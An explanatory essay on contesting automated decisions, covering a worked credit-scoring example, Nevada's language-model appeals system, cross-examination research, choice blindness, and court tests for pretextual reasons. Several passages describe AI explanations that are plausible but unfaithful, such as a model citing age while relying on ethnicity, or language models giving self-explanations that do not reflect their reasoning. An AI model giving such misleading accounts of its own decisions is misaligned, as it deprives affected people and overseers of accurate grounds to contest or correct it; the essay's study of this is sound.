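# Cross-examining AI decisions: statistical explanations, human reasons and a standard of contestability

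## What does it mean to contest a decision made by a statistical model?

Banks, employers, benefit agencies and courts use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a payment or a shorter sentence. To contest such a decision is to argue that it was wrong and get the institution behind it to review it and, if it was wrong, reverse it. Contestability is the ability to do this. People have long appealed against judgments and lodged complaints against officials, and *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) traces the right to contest an automated decision to those procedures. A model's decision is harder to question than a person's. An applicant can ask a loan officer why he turned her down and press him if his answer is unconvincing, but with a statistical model she gets a number and whatever explanation of it someone chooses to send.

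The decision subject is the person an institution makes a decision about. The institution is the decision maker, and it is accountable for the outcome whether or not a model produced it.

### How a score becomes a decision

When someone applies for a loan, the lender cannot observe whether she will repay, so it estimates the probability from features such as her income, debts and payment history. Developers fit a formula that turns these features into a probability of repayment, using the records of past borrowers whose outcomes they know. The lender approves a new applicant if her probability reaches a threshold. The data do not determine where that threshold should be. The tutorial *Logistic credit scoring* treats it as a question of how many defaults the lender will accept, and compares approving 80 per cent of applications with approving only 65 per cent.

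Take an invented bank with an invented, very simple model. It uses four features and adds them up into a score, z:

z = 1.0 + 0.05 × income (in thousands) − 0.04 × debt ratio (in per cent) − 0.6 × missed payments + 0.2 × years in job

The probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^−z), where e is about 2.718. This function turns any score z into a number between 0 and 1, and a score of zero gives one half. The bank approves applicants whose probability is at least 0.60, which requires a z of at least 0.405. One applicant, also invented, has an income of 40 thousand, a debt ratio of 45 per cent, two missed payments and one year in her job.

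| Item | Her value | Calculation | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +1.0 |
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 0.05 × 40 | +2.0 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 45 | −0.04 × 45 | −1.8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −0.6 × 2 | −1.2 |
| Years in job | 1 | 0.2 × 1 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.2 |

Since e^−0.2 is about 0.82, her probability is 1/1.82, or 0.55. The bank refuses her.

The new score of the German credit bureau SCHUFA looks a little like this. It runs from 100 to 999 points and combines twelve criteria. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Many lenders' models are much harder to read. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, now dominate credit benchmarks.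 They beat simple formulas like the one above by a margin that institutions are unwilling to give up. In such a model, a missed payment doesn't change the score by a fixed amount, because its effect can depend on everything else in the file.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give two standards for judging a decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches the fact that the bank cares about, so that people who would repay get the loan and people who would default do not. It is "epistemically correct" if it matches what the applicant's features warrant, so that she gets the loan whenever her true probability of repayment, given those features, clears the threshold. The actual decision can fail both standards because the bank relies on an estimate of that probability and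 on records that may contain errors.

Even an accurate estimate can leave a wide gap between the two standards. Suppose that 0.55 is exactly right. Then about 55 of every hundred applicants with her features would repay, and the bank turns away all hundred. Those 55 refusals are mistakes by the bank's own aim, even though the bank followed its rule correctly. The applicant may well be right that she would have repaid the loan, but the bank already allowed for such cases when it chose its threshold. Later events cannot prove her right either, because she never gets the loan.

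She needs something more specific: an error in the records, a flaw in the estimate, or a further fact that changes her chances. She could also challenge the rule itself by arguing that 0.60 is too strict or that time in a job should not count. Freiesleben and colleagues set that kind of challenge aside. They argue that most disputes never reach a court, and that an institution committed to its own principles should yield to evidence that it has misapplied them. This seems tactically right, but it does little for someone who objects that the bank's principles are unjust.

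### When a language model writes the verdict

Some institutions are turning to a different kind of system, the language model, which is the technology behind chatbots. It takes in and produces text, and doesn't need a list of features fixed beforehand. In March 2026 Nevada's employment agency was about to start using one, run by Google, for appeals over unemployment benefit. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a state employee called a referee still holds the hearing, but the system then reviews the evidence, checks the relevant Nevada law and produces a ruling that the referee must approve. It works from transcripts of the video hearings and compares them with earlier cases, as Route Fifty reported in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

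The verdict here is prose with reasons, much like a human referee's, with no z and no 0.60. This makes it look easier to question than a score, but the reasons are more text from the same model and may not describe how it reached the verdict. A language model's account of why it gave an answer is a self-explanation. It is faithful only if it names what produced the answer, and good prose is not evidence that it does.

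The two systems also make different mistakes. In tests on old appeals, the Nevada system sometimes referred to the wrong state law, and it did not gather information from all the documents. The agency's director told The Nevada Independent that both faults were gone. The loan formula could make neither mistake, because it applies no law and cannot skip a missed payment in its record.

Some systems combine the two. Researchers have proposed using a language model to turn a credit model's output into a readable letter. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) has language models estimate the probability of repayment themselves, alongside a conventional model.

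### Three purposes of an explanation

Google's contract with Nevada requires the system to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. A claimant who loses her appeal learns from this that the system is usually right, but not whether it was right in her case. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, account for this by separating three purposes an explanation may serve: justification, recourse and contestability.

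Justification concerns the model as a whole and everyone subject to it. Developers and decision makers bear the burden of proving that the model is reliable, that it treats groups fairly, and that the quantity it predicts is a good stand-in for what matters. In one notorious case, health costs were a poor stand-in for health needs. Experts are needed to produce and check the evidence, which is mostly a track record, so ordinary people can ask only for assurance that someone competent has done this.

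Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. The bank might tell the applicant that it would approve her at an income of 45 thousand, since z would then be 0.45 and the probability 0.61. Such advice presupposes that the refusal was correct. Huang and Grote call the setting cooperative because the applicant trusts the model and wants to know how to meet its criteria.

Contestability concerns a decision already made, and here the applicant and the bank are adversaries. The applicant suspects an error. The bank may prefer that she not find one, since an error can damage trust in it or expose it to liability. The same sentence about 45 thousand can also help her contest the decision, but only by luck. If she earns 46 thousand, it shows her that the bank has her income wrong.

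Huang and Grote define contestability by the information a person would need to demand that the decision maker revoke its decision. The broader definition at the start of this section also requires that the person have somewhere to take that information. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes a six-part procedure, attributed to Lyons and colleagues: the decision, notice of it, notice that the person may contest it, an explanation, a way to lodge the challenge, and a review. On that account, a bank could explain a decision very well and still not make it contestable, because the person might have no way to challenge it.

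Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much an applicant must show. The triggering standard is the evidence needed to start a review, and the overturn standard is the greater evidence needed to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly ask what would warrant a reversal, which explains much of their harsher view of current explanations. A sign that the model makes mistakes in cases close to the applicant's might justify a review without settling whether her own refusal was a mistake.

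Huang and Grote place the burden of detecting an error on the decision subject, whereas *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* holds that the operator should have to prove its decision fair and compliant. The two views are compatible if the subject's task ends once she has raised a serious doubt. Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that no human takes part in the decision. In Nevada a referee does, and a claimant there would need to know how the referee assessed the draft as well as how the draft was produced.

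### Cross-examination

NIST's *cross examination*, an entry in a lexicon of forensic science, defines cross-examination as the opportunity for a lawyer, or for a party without one, to question a witness whom the opposing party has called. Its purpose, according to USLegal's *Cross Examination Law and Legal Definition*, is to test the witness's credibility before the judge or jury who decides what happened, and to bring out contradictions and improbabilities in earlier testimony. Follow-up questions are important to this test because the questioner hears each answer before choosing the next question, so the witness cannot rely on a single well-prepared statement.

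When a bank refuses an applicant by letter, the bank chooses the explanation, the applicant cannot ask a follow-up question, and if she complains, the bank itself may judge whether its answer was good enough.

Even with a better procedure, questioning a model differs from questioning a witness. The loan formula always returns 0.2 for the same four numbers, and it has no earlier testimony to contradict. The applicant can, however, run it again on altered inputs of her choosing, which is a what-if query. Cross-examining the model also means questioning the bank, because only its staff can explain how it collected its data or why it picked these four features.

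### What the applicant might ask

An applicant who was refused a loan might want to ask the bank whether its information is right, whether the reason it gave was the real one, whether someone like her would have got the loan, and what it left out.

The applicant has the clearest case when the bank's information about her is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues list some ordinary errors, such as an outdated employment status, a duplicate entry in a credit history, and a public record that belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant usually knows only the details she entered herself. Suppose one of her two missed payments belongs to someone with the same name. Correcting the record raises z to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69, and the bank would approve her. It could reject her challenge only by doubting its own model. However, an explanation is a poor tool for finding such errors.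 Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. Because clerical errors are more or less random, the explanation she receives may not mention the wrong entry, and it would be far simpler to show her the file and ask. The arbitration service AAA-ICDR (2025) includes a check of this kind in its AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The parties review the AI's understanding of their submissions before any decision is made, and a human arbitrator then revises the outcome and issues the award.

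The real reason for a decision can be hard to identify even when the whole formula is known. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it rejected her because of her missed payments. They took 1.2 off her score, but her debt ratio took off 1.8. One fewer missed payment would have got her the loan, and so would a debt ratio of 39 per cent. Several answers are true, and the bank can pick the one that suits it. Researchers have methods for dividing a score among its features and for finding small changes that would reverse a decision, but somebody still has to choose among the results. With a language model, there isn't even a short formula to check the stated reason against.

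Asking a human officer about someone like her tests whether the officer is consistent. The formula gives 0.55 to anyone with the same four values, so the question becomes useful when the other person differs in a single respect. An applicant with one missed payment and otherwise the same record is a comparator, a case that helps to test whether the stated reason was decisive. Treating near-identical people differently can be justified, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old and approves an 18-year-old. Another model might also have approved her. Developers could have built many models from the same data by the same process, all about equally accurate, and these can disagree about a particular person, which is called predictive multiplicity. If half of them would have approved her, her refusal depends heavily on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that starts off a training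 run. Her 0.55 is close enough to the threshold of 0.60 to make this a real possibility.

The last question concerns relevant facts that the formula leaves out. It has no term for the applicant's savings, a guarantor, or the reason she missed two payments. Such a fact is overruling evidence if counting it would reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues draw a comparison with a student whose professor accuses her of cheating. She brings her drafts, her handwritten notes and the version history of her essay, and the professor can consider them on the spot, although no rule listed them in advance. A fixed formula can't take new kinds of evidence into account, so the roles reverse and the applicant has to explain why the new fact lifts her chances past 0.60. The bank has no model that includes the new fact either, so somebody there has to judge how much her savings should count. In practice,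 Freiesleben and colleagues observe, the two sides often end up negotiating.

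## How well does questioning test human reasons?

Questioning a loan officer about his reasons helps a refused applicant to the extent that it separates sound reasons from unsound ones. Most of the evidence on how well questioning does this comes from courts and from psychologists who have copied lawyers' methods in the laboratory.

A cross-examiner checks whether a witness misperceived the event, misremembers it, is lying, or means something different by a word than the listener does. Suppose an officer at the invented bank had interviewed the applicant, refused her, and told her that her record was weak. He might have misread her file, confused her with another customer, or hidden his real motive. Or by "record" he might have meant her single year in her job, while she took him to mean her missed payments. A few follow-up questions could reveal any of these faults.

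John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981) the US Supreme Court relied on it as a safeguard against mistaken eyewitness identification. Many lawyers also believe that it poses no problem for a truthful witness, according to *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses. Psychologists can test both whether cross-examination corrects false accounts and whether it leaves true ones unchanged, because in an experiment they know what really happened.

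### What questioning does to true answers

In 2003 Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-old children on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later an interviewer asked each child to recall the visit and then answer four yes-or-no questions. Eight months later the children watched a video of this interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. The researchers took much of the script from court transcripts. A child who had said she tried on handcuffs was told that they must have been heavy, then that the interviewer didn't believe her and that someone had told her to say it.

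Eighty-five per cent of these children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. The children were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Their accuracy afterwards was no better than guessing, even among those who had first got every answer right.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better. They gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, as a test of truth requires, but they still changed 43 per cent of their right answers and became less accurate overall. This can happen when most of the original answers are right. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 of them right, changing 43 per cent of the right answers would add about 34 errors, while at most 20 wrong answers could be corrected.

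The children had mostly kept their memories but gave way to the interviewer. Zajac and colleagues describe an experiment in which some children heard the original questions again instead of being cross-examined. Their accuracy fell too, but it fell several times more among those who were cross-examined. In another experiment, Righarts and colleagues cross-examined some children within three days of the first interview and others after eight months, and the first group did no better. A week after cross-examination, an adult who had been on the trip but had not interviewed anyone asked the original questions again, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. When a language model changes its answer under challenge, the change may similarly reflect the pressure rather than an error in the original answer.

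These experiments differ from a trial in ways that could matter. The event was a pleasant outing, the questioning took place at school, and the script could not adapt to what a child said. Crossman and colleagues had experienced trial lawyers question twelve children aged three to five without a script, after an experimenter had interviewed the children suggestively. Many of the children who had formed false beliefs became accurate under cross-examination. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, but a sample of twelve is too small to show much either way. In one set of trial transcripts, 75 per cent of complainants aged 5 to 13 changed some part of their testimony, but nobody can say how many of those changes were corrections.

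Fogliati and Bussey (2015) tested both parts of Wigmore's claim in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*. They staged an event for 149 children, then coached some to allege a transgression they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen. A third group had seen a transgression but was not coached. As Wigmore claimed, cross-examination was better at getting coached liars to tell the truth than repeating the ordinary questions. But it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations, and it made children less accurate about neutral events. A court doesn't know whether a child's allegation is a coached lie, so a retraction alone is weak evidence that the allegation was false.

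### Adults and the wording of questions

Adults also change their testimony under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), 22 students watched a video of a staged theft. Some watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, unaware that they had seen slightly different versions, and they picked up errors from each other. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined every student, instructed to get them to change their testimony on four points. Nearly three-quarters changed at least one, though nobody changed all four, and accuracy fell by 26 per cent. By the end, the students who had picked up errors from a partner were no less accurate than the others, so the questioning had removed the difference between more and less reliable witnesses instead of exposing it. The study is small, and because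 every student was cross-examined, some of the decline may be ordinary forgetting.

Part of the damage comes from how lawyers ask questions. Legal textbooks advise them to take their own witnesses through events in order but to approach the other side's witnesses indirectly, and many jump between topics without warning. Perry and colleagues, whose work Zajac and colleagues summarise, compared plain questions with questions in "lawyerese", with double negatives and multiple parts. Children could nearly always tell whether they had understood a plain question, but when they thought they had understood one in lawyerese, they were right only 54 per cent of the time. Adults also have trouble with negatives. Leading questions, which suggest the desired answer, have lowered adults' accuracy in some experiments but left it unchanged or even raised it in others.

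A court can change how questions to a child are worded and still let the lawyer challenge the child's evidence. Several countries, including New Zealand and South Africa, use intermediaries trained in child development, who check a lawyer's questions beforehand and sometimes put them to the child themselves. Department of Justice Canada's *VII Children's in-court evidence* describes this practice and some of its drawbacks, such as intermediaries who interrupt too often. It also cites a study suggesting that cross-examination of children has not become simpler over the decades and may have become more complex.

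These experiments are limited evidence about loan officers, for two reasons. The experimenters scored only the witnesses' answers, whereas a judge also sees how a witness came to change an answer and can discount a retraction made under bullying. Also, a witness reports an event, while an officer reports why he did something. Still, the findings give the applicant reason for caution. An officer may drop a true explanation under pressure or stick to a false one, so his response alone doesn't show her whether the explanation was true. The researchers could tell whether a changed answer was more accurate only because they had an independent record of the event. She would need something similar, such as the file the officer read or his decisions about other applicants.

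### Do people know their own reasons?

An officer might read the file correctly, remember it well, speak clearly and mean every word, and still be wrong about why he refused her. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that such errors are common. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their own reasons much as an onlooker would, from common ideas about what makes a thing attractive. An officer who cites missed payments may likewise be giving the standard reason for refusing a loan, even if something else led him to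 refuse this one.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than it seems. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers tend to inspect such a row from left to right, comparing each item with the last. Position may then have affected only the order of the comparisons, and "this one seemed better" may be a true report of what decided the choice. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal reports as data*, argue that people can report fairly well what they are attending to during a task, but do much worse when asked afterwards to explain why they acted as they did. On that view, an officer's notes from the day of the decision deserve more trust than the account he gives after a complaint.

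Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's reasons more directly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. These explanations showed much the same confidence, emotion and detail as the ones people gave for their real choices. Some of the same researchers later got a similar result with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than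 a third of the swaps.

What the experiment implies is open to dispute. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, observes that the participants gave no reasons for their original choice, so the experiment does not show that those reasons would have been wrong. It does show that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in a decision. A choice between two strangers' faces also matters less to the chooser than a loan does to a bank, and leaves less of a record. But the similarity between the two sets of explanations suggests that rationalisations are hard to spot by listening carefully. Legal tests for pretext, which look behind an employer's stated reason, mostly target people who knowingly conceal their real motive, whereas these participants were not lying.

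### What reasons are for

Some of these failures are to be expected if Mercier and Sperber (2011) are right. In *Why do humans reason?*, they argue that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. People would then be easy on their own arguments and hard on everyone else's, and a reason would get a proper test only once somebody disagreed.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The selective laziness of reasoning*, adapted choice blindness to test how critically people judge their own arguments. Participants solved reasoning problems and justified their answers. Later the researchers showed them one of their own answers, with its justification, as if it came from another participant. Among those who did not notice that the answer was their own, more than half rejected the argument they had given, and they did so more often when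 their answer had been wrong. So people were able to find fault with these arguments but had not done so when they first gave them.

This is a good argument for letting the applicant reply to the officer, or for having a colleague review his decision. But such an exchange tests whether a reason is good, not whether it was the officer's actual reason. Her missed payments might be a sound reason to refuse her even if he did so because he disliked her accent. If she says that the bank misjudged her chances of repaying, it mostly matters whether the reason is sound. But if she says that it discriminated against her, she needs to know why he refused her, and a better argument for the refusal makes that harder to find out.

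Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, goes further and defends rationalising. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which can carry useful information they have never put into words. A person who invents beliefs and desires that would have made his action sensible turns some of that information into a form he can reason with. An experienced loan officer might refuse an applicant on a hunch and afterwards tell himself that frequent job changes worry him. He has made up the reasoning, but the link between job changes and default may be real, and next time he can weigh it openly. Rationalising is only as useful as the habit behind it, though. The officer could rationalise a prejudice just as fluently, and anything he learns won't help the applicant he has already refused.

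### Is there a double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use psychological evidence of this kind to defend machines. They worry that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so hold automated ones to an unrealistically high standard. A human decision maker gives practical reasons, the beliefs and aims that made his decision seem sensible, and nobody asks him to explain how his brain works. Zerilli and colleagues think a machine should have to give the same kind of explanation and no more. This means explaining the machine as if it were an agent with beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. On this view, the bank could say that its model took the applicant for a poor risk because of her missed payments, without explaining how the model works.

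The Psychologist reports a related argument from researchers who think people "delude" themselves that they understand human decision makers. They argue that a solid record of good decisions should ease doubts about either a person or an algorithm. Such a record helps justify decisions but doesn't help people contest them.

The experiments support one premise of Zerilli and colleagues' argument, that people can be sincerely mistaken about their reasons. They don't show that people are as opaque as machines, because none of them compared the two. In 2022, Peters knew of no study that had tested whether human or machine explanations better predict the decisions they explain. He also objects that Zerilli and colleagues go from observing that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives to denying that human decisions are ever more transparent than machine decisions. Even if people and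 machines were equally opaque, it wouldn't follow that practical reasons are enough, because one could as easily conclude that loan officers are held to too low a standard.

Peters's own case for a difference rests on what people do after giving a reason. If a recruiter rejects one candidate for lack of experience and then defends hiring another who has none, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People expect such criticism, so they tend to make their later decisions consistent with what they have said. Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness work. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, those whose choice had been swapped kept choosing the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. Strandberg and colleagues tricked people into thinking they had taken the opposite view of a policy, and the change in attitude lasted a week, especially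 among those who had given reasons for it.

A separate program that writes explanations for a complex model does not influence the model's decisions in this way. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, with an explanation program that cites age instead because the two are correlated in the data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A judge who gave age as his reason would at least feel some pressure to decide by age from then on.

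The follow-ups are awkward evidence for Peters because the participants were sticking to reasons for a choice they had not made. Suppose the officer refused the applicant on a whim, blamed her missed payments, and from then on refused everyone with two missed payments. Later applicants could predict his decisions better, but his record would seem to confirm a reason that played no part in her refusal. Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change what caused a past decision, and she wants a past decision reversed. He also takes it as a good sign that people seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, but that means little in lending, where applicants never see each other's files.

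Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines without assuming that people know themselves well. They use the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. From the intentional stance, the plane's stability system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That description is accurate, but it omits that the system relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. An investigator needs to know about the design to see what went wrong and how to prevent it. Similarly, a bank that has attributed a namesake's missed payment to a loan applicant can truthfully say that its model classified her as an unreliable payer. To find the error, she needs to know that the bank matches records by name alone.

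Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that brain processes sometimes explain human behaviour better than intentions do, as when a neurological disorder makes patients swear involuntarily. But neuroscience can rarely explain an ordinary decision this way, whereas engineers can often explain an algorithm's decision by how it works. People also choose how to build algorithms and can change them far more easily than brains, so they bear more responsibility for the results. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard for algorithms as a default that other considerations can override, for instance if it would keep a powerful but opaque system from producing a breakthrough. They also suggest that a person's right to privacy might justify asking less of people. Choice blindness doesn't undermine this argument, which assumes only that a bank can usually inspect its model more easily than its loan officer's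 mind.

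## What separates an explanation from a persuasive rationalisation?

A faithful explanation names what produced the decision, while a rationalisation makes the decision look justified by naming something that did not produce it. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because of her accent but blames her missed payments, he is giving a rationalisation. Missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan, but they are not why he refused this one. The distinction does not depend on whether he is lying or whether she believes him.

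### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson drew this distinction in "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963). Many philosophers then held that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of his kneeling. For Davidson, a person's reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. The officer wants to avoid bad loans and believes that refusing this applicant would avoid one. He can have both the attitude and the belief, and refuse her, without refusing her because of them. People often have several reasons for an action but act on only one. Davidson argued that only causation can explain which one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* sets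 out.

If Davidson is right, whether a reason supports a decision is a separate question from whether it produced the decision. The applicant's accent produced the officer's refusal but does not justify it. Similarly, if one of her two missed payments belongs to a namesake, a model's explanation of "two missed payments on your file" correctly names part of what lowered her score but is a bad reason to refuse her. That explanation at least tells her what to challenge, whereas the officer's rationalisation would lead her to argue about her payments, and she could win that argument without addressing his real motive.

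### Why a convincing explanation proves little

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the same distinction for language software. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a program trained on explanations written by people becomes good at producing what a person would say, but nothing in its training guarantees that the text matches the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

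Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. A reader can only compare the explanation with her own idea of what a sensible model would do. The applicant would find "missed payments" believable from any bank, including one whose model ignored them. Persuasiveness would be evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations persuaded people more often than unfaithful ones, and the choice-blindness experiments give little reason to expect that. A bank would weaken the connection further by choosing the wording that draws the fewest complaints.

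An explanation can even help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of a model's outputs. The system actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible and would make better decisions as a result, although the highlighting does not show how the model works.

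In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied the steps that some language models write out before answering. They deleted single sentences from these steps to see which deletions changed a later sentence, then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This may overstate the problem, because the test concerned influence on a later sentence and not on the model's final answer. In one question, the influential sentence was a filler remark about going step by step, where few readers would think to look. But the applicant would have no better way to tell which sentences in a written refusal mattered.

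Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. Researchers instead change the model or its input and observe the effect. One test replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones. Some explanation methods give the same output afterwards, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites this as proof that they explain nothing about the model. Another test, called erasure, deletes the parts of the input marked as important in the explanation and checks whether the decision changes.

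*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. This test is useful, but an unfaithful explanation can pass it. Peters gives the example of a model that relies on ethnicity while its explanation cites age. An observer who believed the explanation would predict many of the decisions correctly but be wrong about their cause. To find the mistake, she would need cases in which age and ethnicity lead to different predictions.

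No explanation is likely to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. Even for the invented bank's short formula, only the whole calculation fully accounts for the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and assess whether it is faithful enough for its use.

### Was the reason there at the time?

Courts have long had to decide whether people's stated reasons are the real ones, and they look for evidence outside the statement. They can check when the reason first appeared, since a reason that someone thought of after a decision cannot have produced it.

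American courts hold government agencies to the reasons they gave when they acted. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulated the company, was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it required them to give up those shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while other preferred shareholders could exchange theirs for stock in the new company. The Commission said it was applying principles the courts had already established.

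The Court found that the courts had established no such principles. The Commission then offered what may have been a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that its long experience with such cases justified a strict rule. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, because the Commission had not relied on it when making the order. The Commission's original reason was apparently its real one rather than a rationalisation, but it was legally wrong.

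The Commission rewrote its reasoning and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court let stand in 1947, so the rule did not save the managers' shares. The rule also has a limited reach, because judges may uphold an Act of Congress or a lower court's judgment on grounds that nobody gave at the time, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out. If a similar rule applied to the bank, the bank could not tell the applicant that her job was the problem and then defend the refusal by citing her debts. She would at least know which reason she had to answer. But an agency or a bank could easily satisfy the rule by writing down a false reason on the day of the decision.

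### Did the account change, and does it fit the record?

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a false reason given at the time of the decision. In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. After opponents sued, he kept the same reason but changed his account of where it came from. In a second memo, he disclosed that he had been considering the question for some time and that his own department had asked whether Justice would make the request.

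A changed account is weak evidence by itself. Witnesses can abandon true answers under pressure, and a program's explanations can be consistent but wrong if they always cite the same wrong feature. Here the change mattered because it led the challengers to demand the complete record, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

The record showed that the Secretary began working to add the question about a week after taking office, and it contained no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office before Commerce settled on voting rights. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's request letter, and Justice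 later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The Supreme Court concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". It objected that the only reason the Secretary gave did not explain what he had done. In the same judgment, it accepted that the decision was reasonable on the evidence before him. It did not object to unstated reasons as such, since agencies routinely have political motives alongside their stated reasons. The Court did not rule the question itself unlawful, and it sent the matter back to the department.

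Justice Thomas, dissenting from this part of the judgment, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason, and warned that political opponents can always allege a hidden motive. A bank could make a similar complaint if every refused applicant could search its internal correspondence. The majority agreed that courts should rarely examine so large a record. An applicant will usually have nothing to check the letter against.

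### Did similar people get the same treatment?

Comparing cases can expose a false reason even without access to anyone's private emails. In American criminal trials, each side may remove a set number of prospective jurors without giving a reason, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) prosecutors may not remove jurors because of their race. If the defendant produces enough initial evidence of discrimination, the prosecutor must give a reason unconnected with race, and the judge must decide whether it was the real reason.

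In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court compared the jurors whom Texas prosecutors had removed with those they had kept. If the reason given for removing a black juror applies just as well to an otherwise similar juror of another race who was allowed to serve, that is evidence of discrimination. The two jurors need not be identical. The Court voted six to three to order a new trial, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

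The Court applied the same test in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). Mississippi had tried Curtis Flowers, who is black, six times for the same four murders. At the sixth trial the prosecutor removed Carolyn Wright, a black prospective juror, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. The trial took place in a town of about 5,000 people, where such connections are common. Wright had some connection to 34 people involved in the case. Three white prospective jurors, Pamela Chesteen, Bobby Lester and Harold Waller, knew 31, 27 and 18 such people. Chesteen and Lester had also met members of Flowers's family through their work at a bank. The prosecutor put no individual follow-up questions to these three about their connections, and he accepted Chesteen and Lester.

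The prosecutor did not ask the others about their connections, so it would be hard to believe him if he claimed that Wright's 34 exceeded a limit and 31 did not. He asked the five black jurors he removed 145 questions in all, and the 11 white jurors who served only 12. As the Court observed, uneven questioning gives a prosecutor material for excuses and makes comparison harder, because the record contains little about the people he accepted. A bank could create the same problem by investigating some applicants closely and approving others with little scrutiny.

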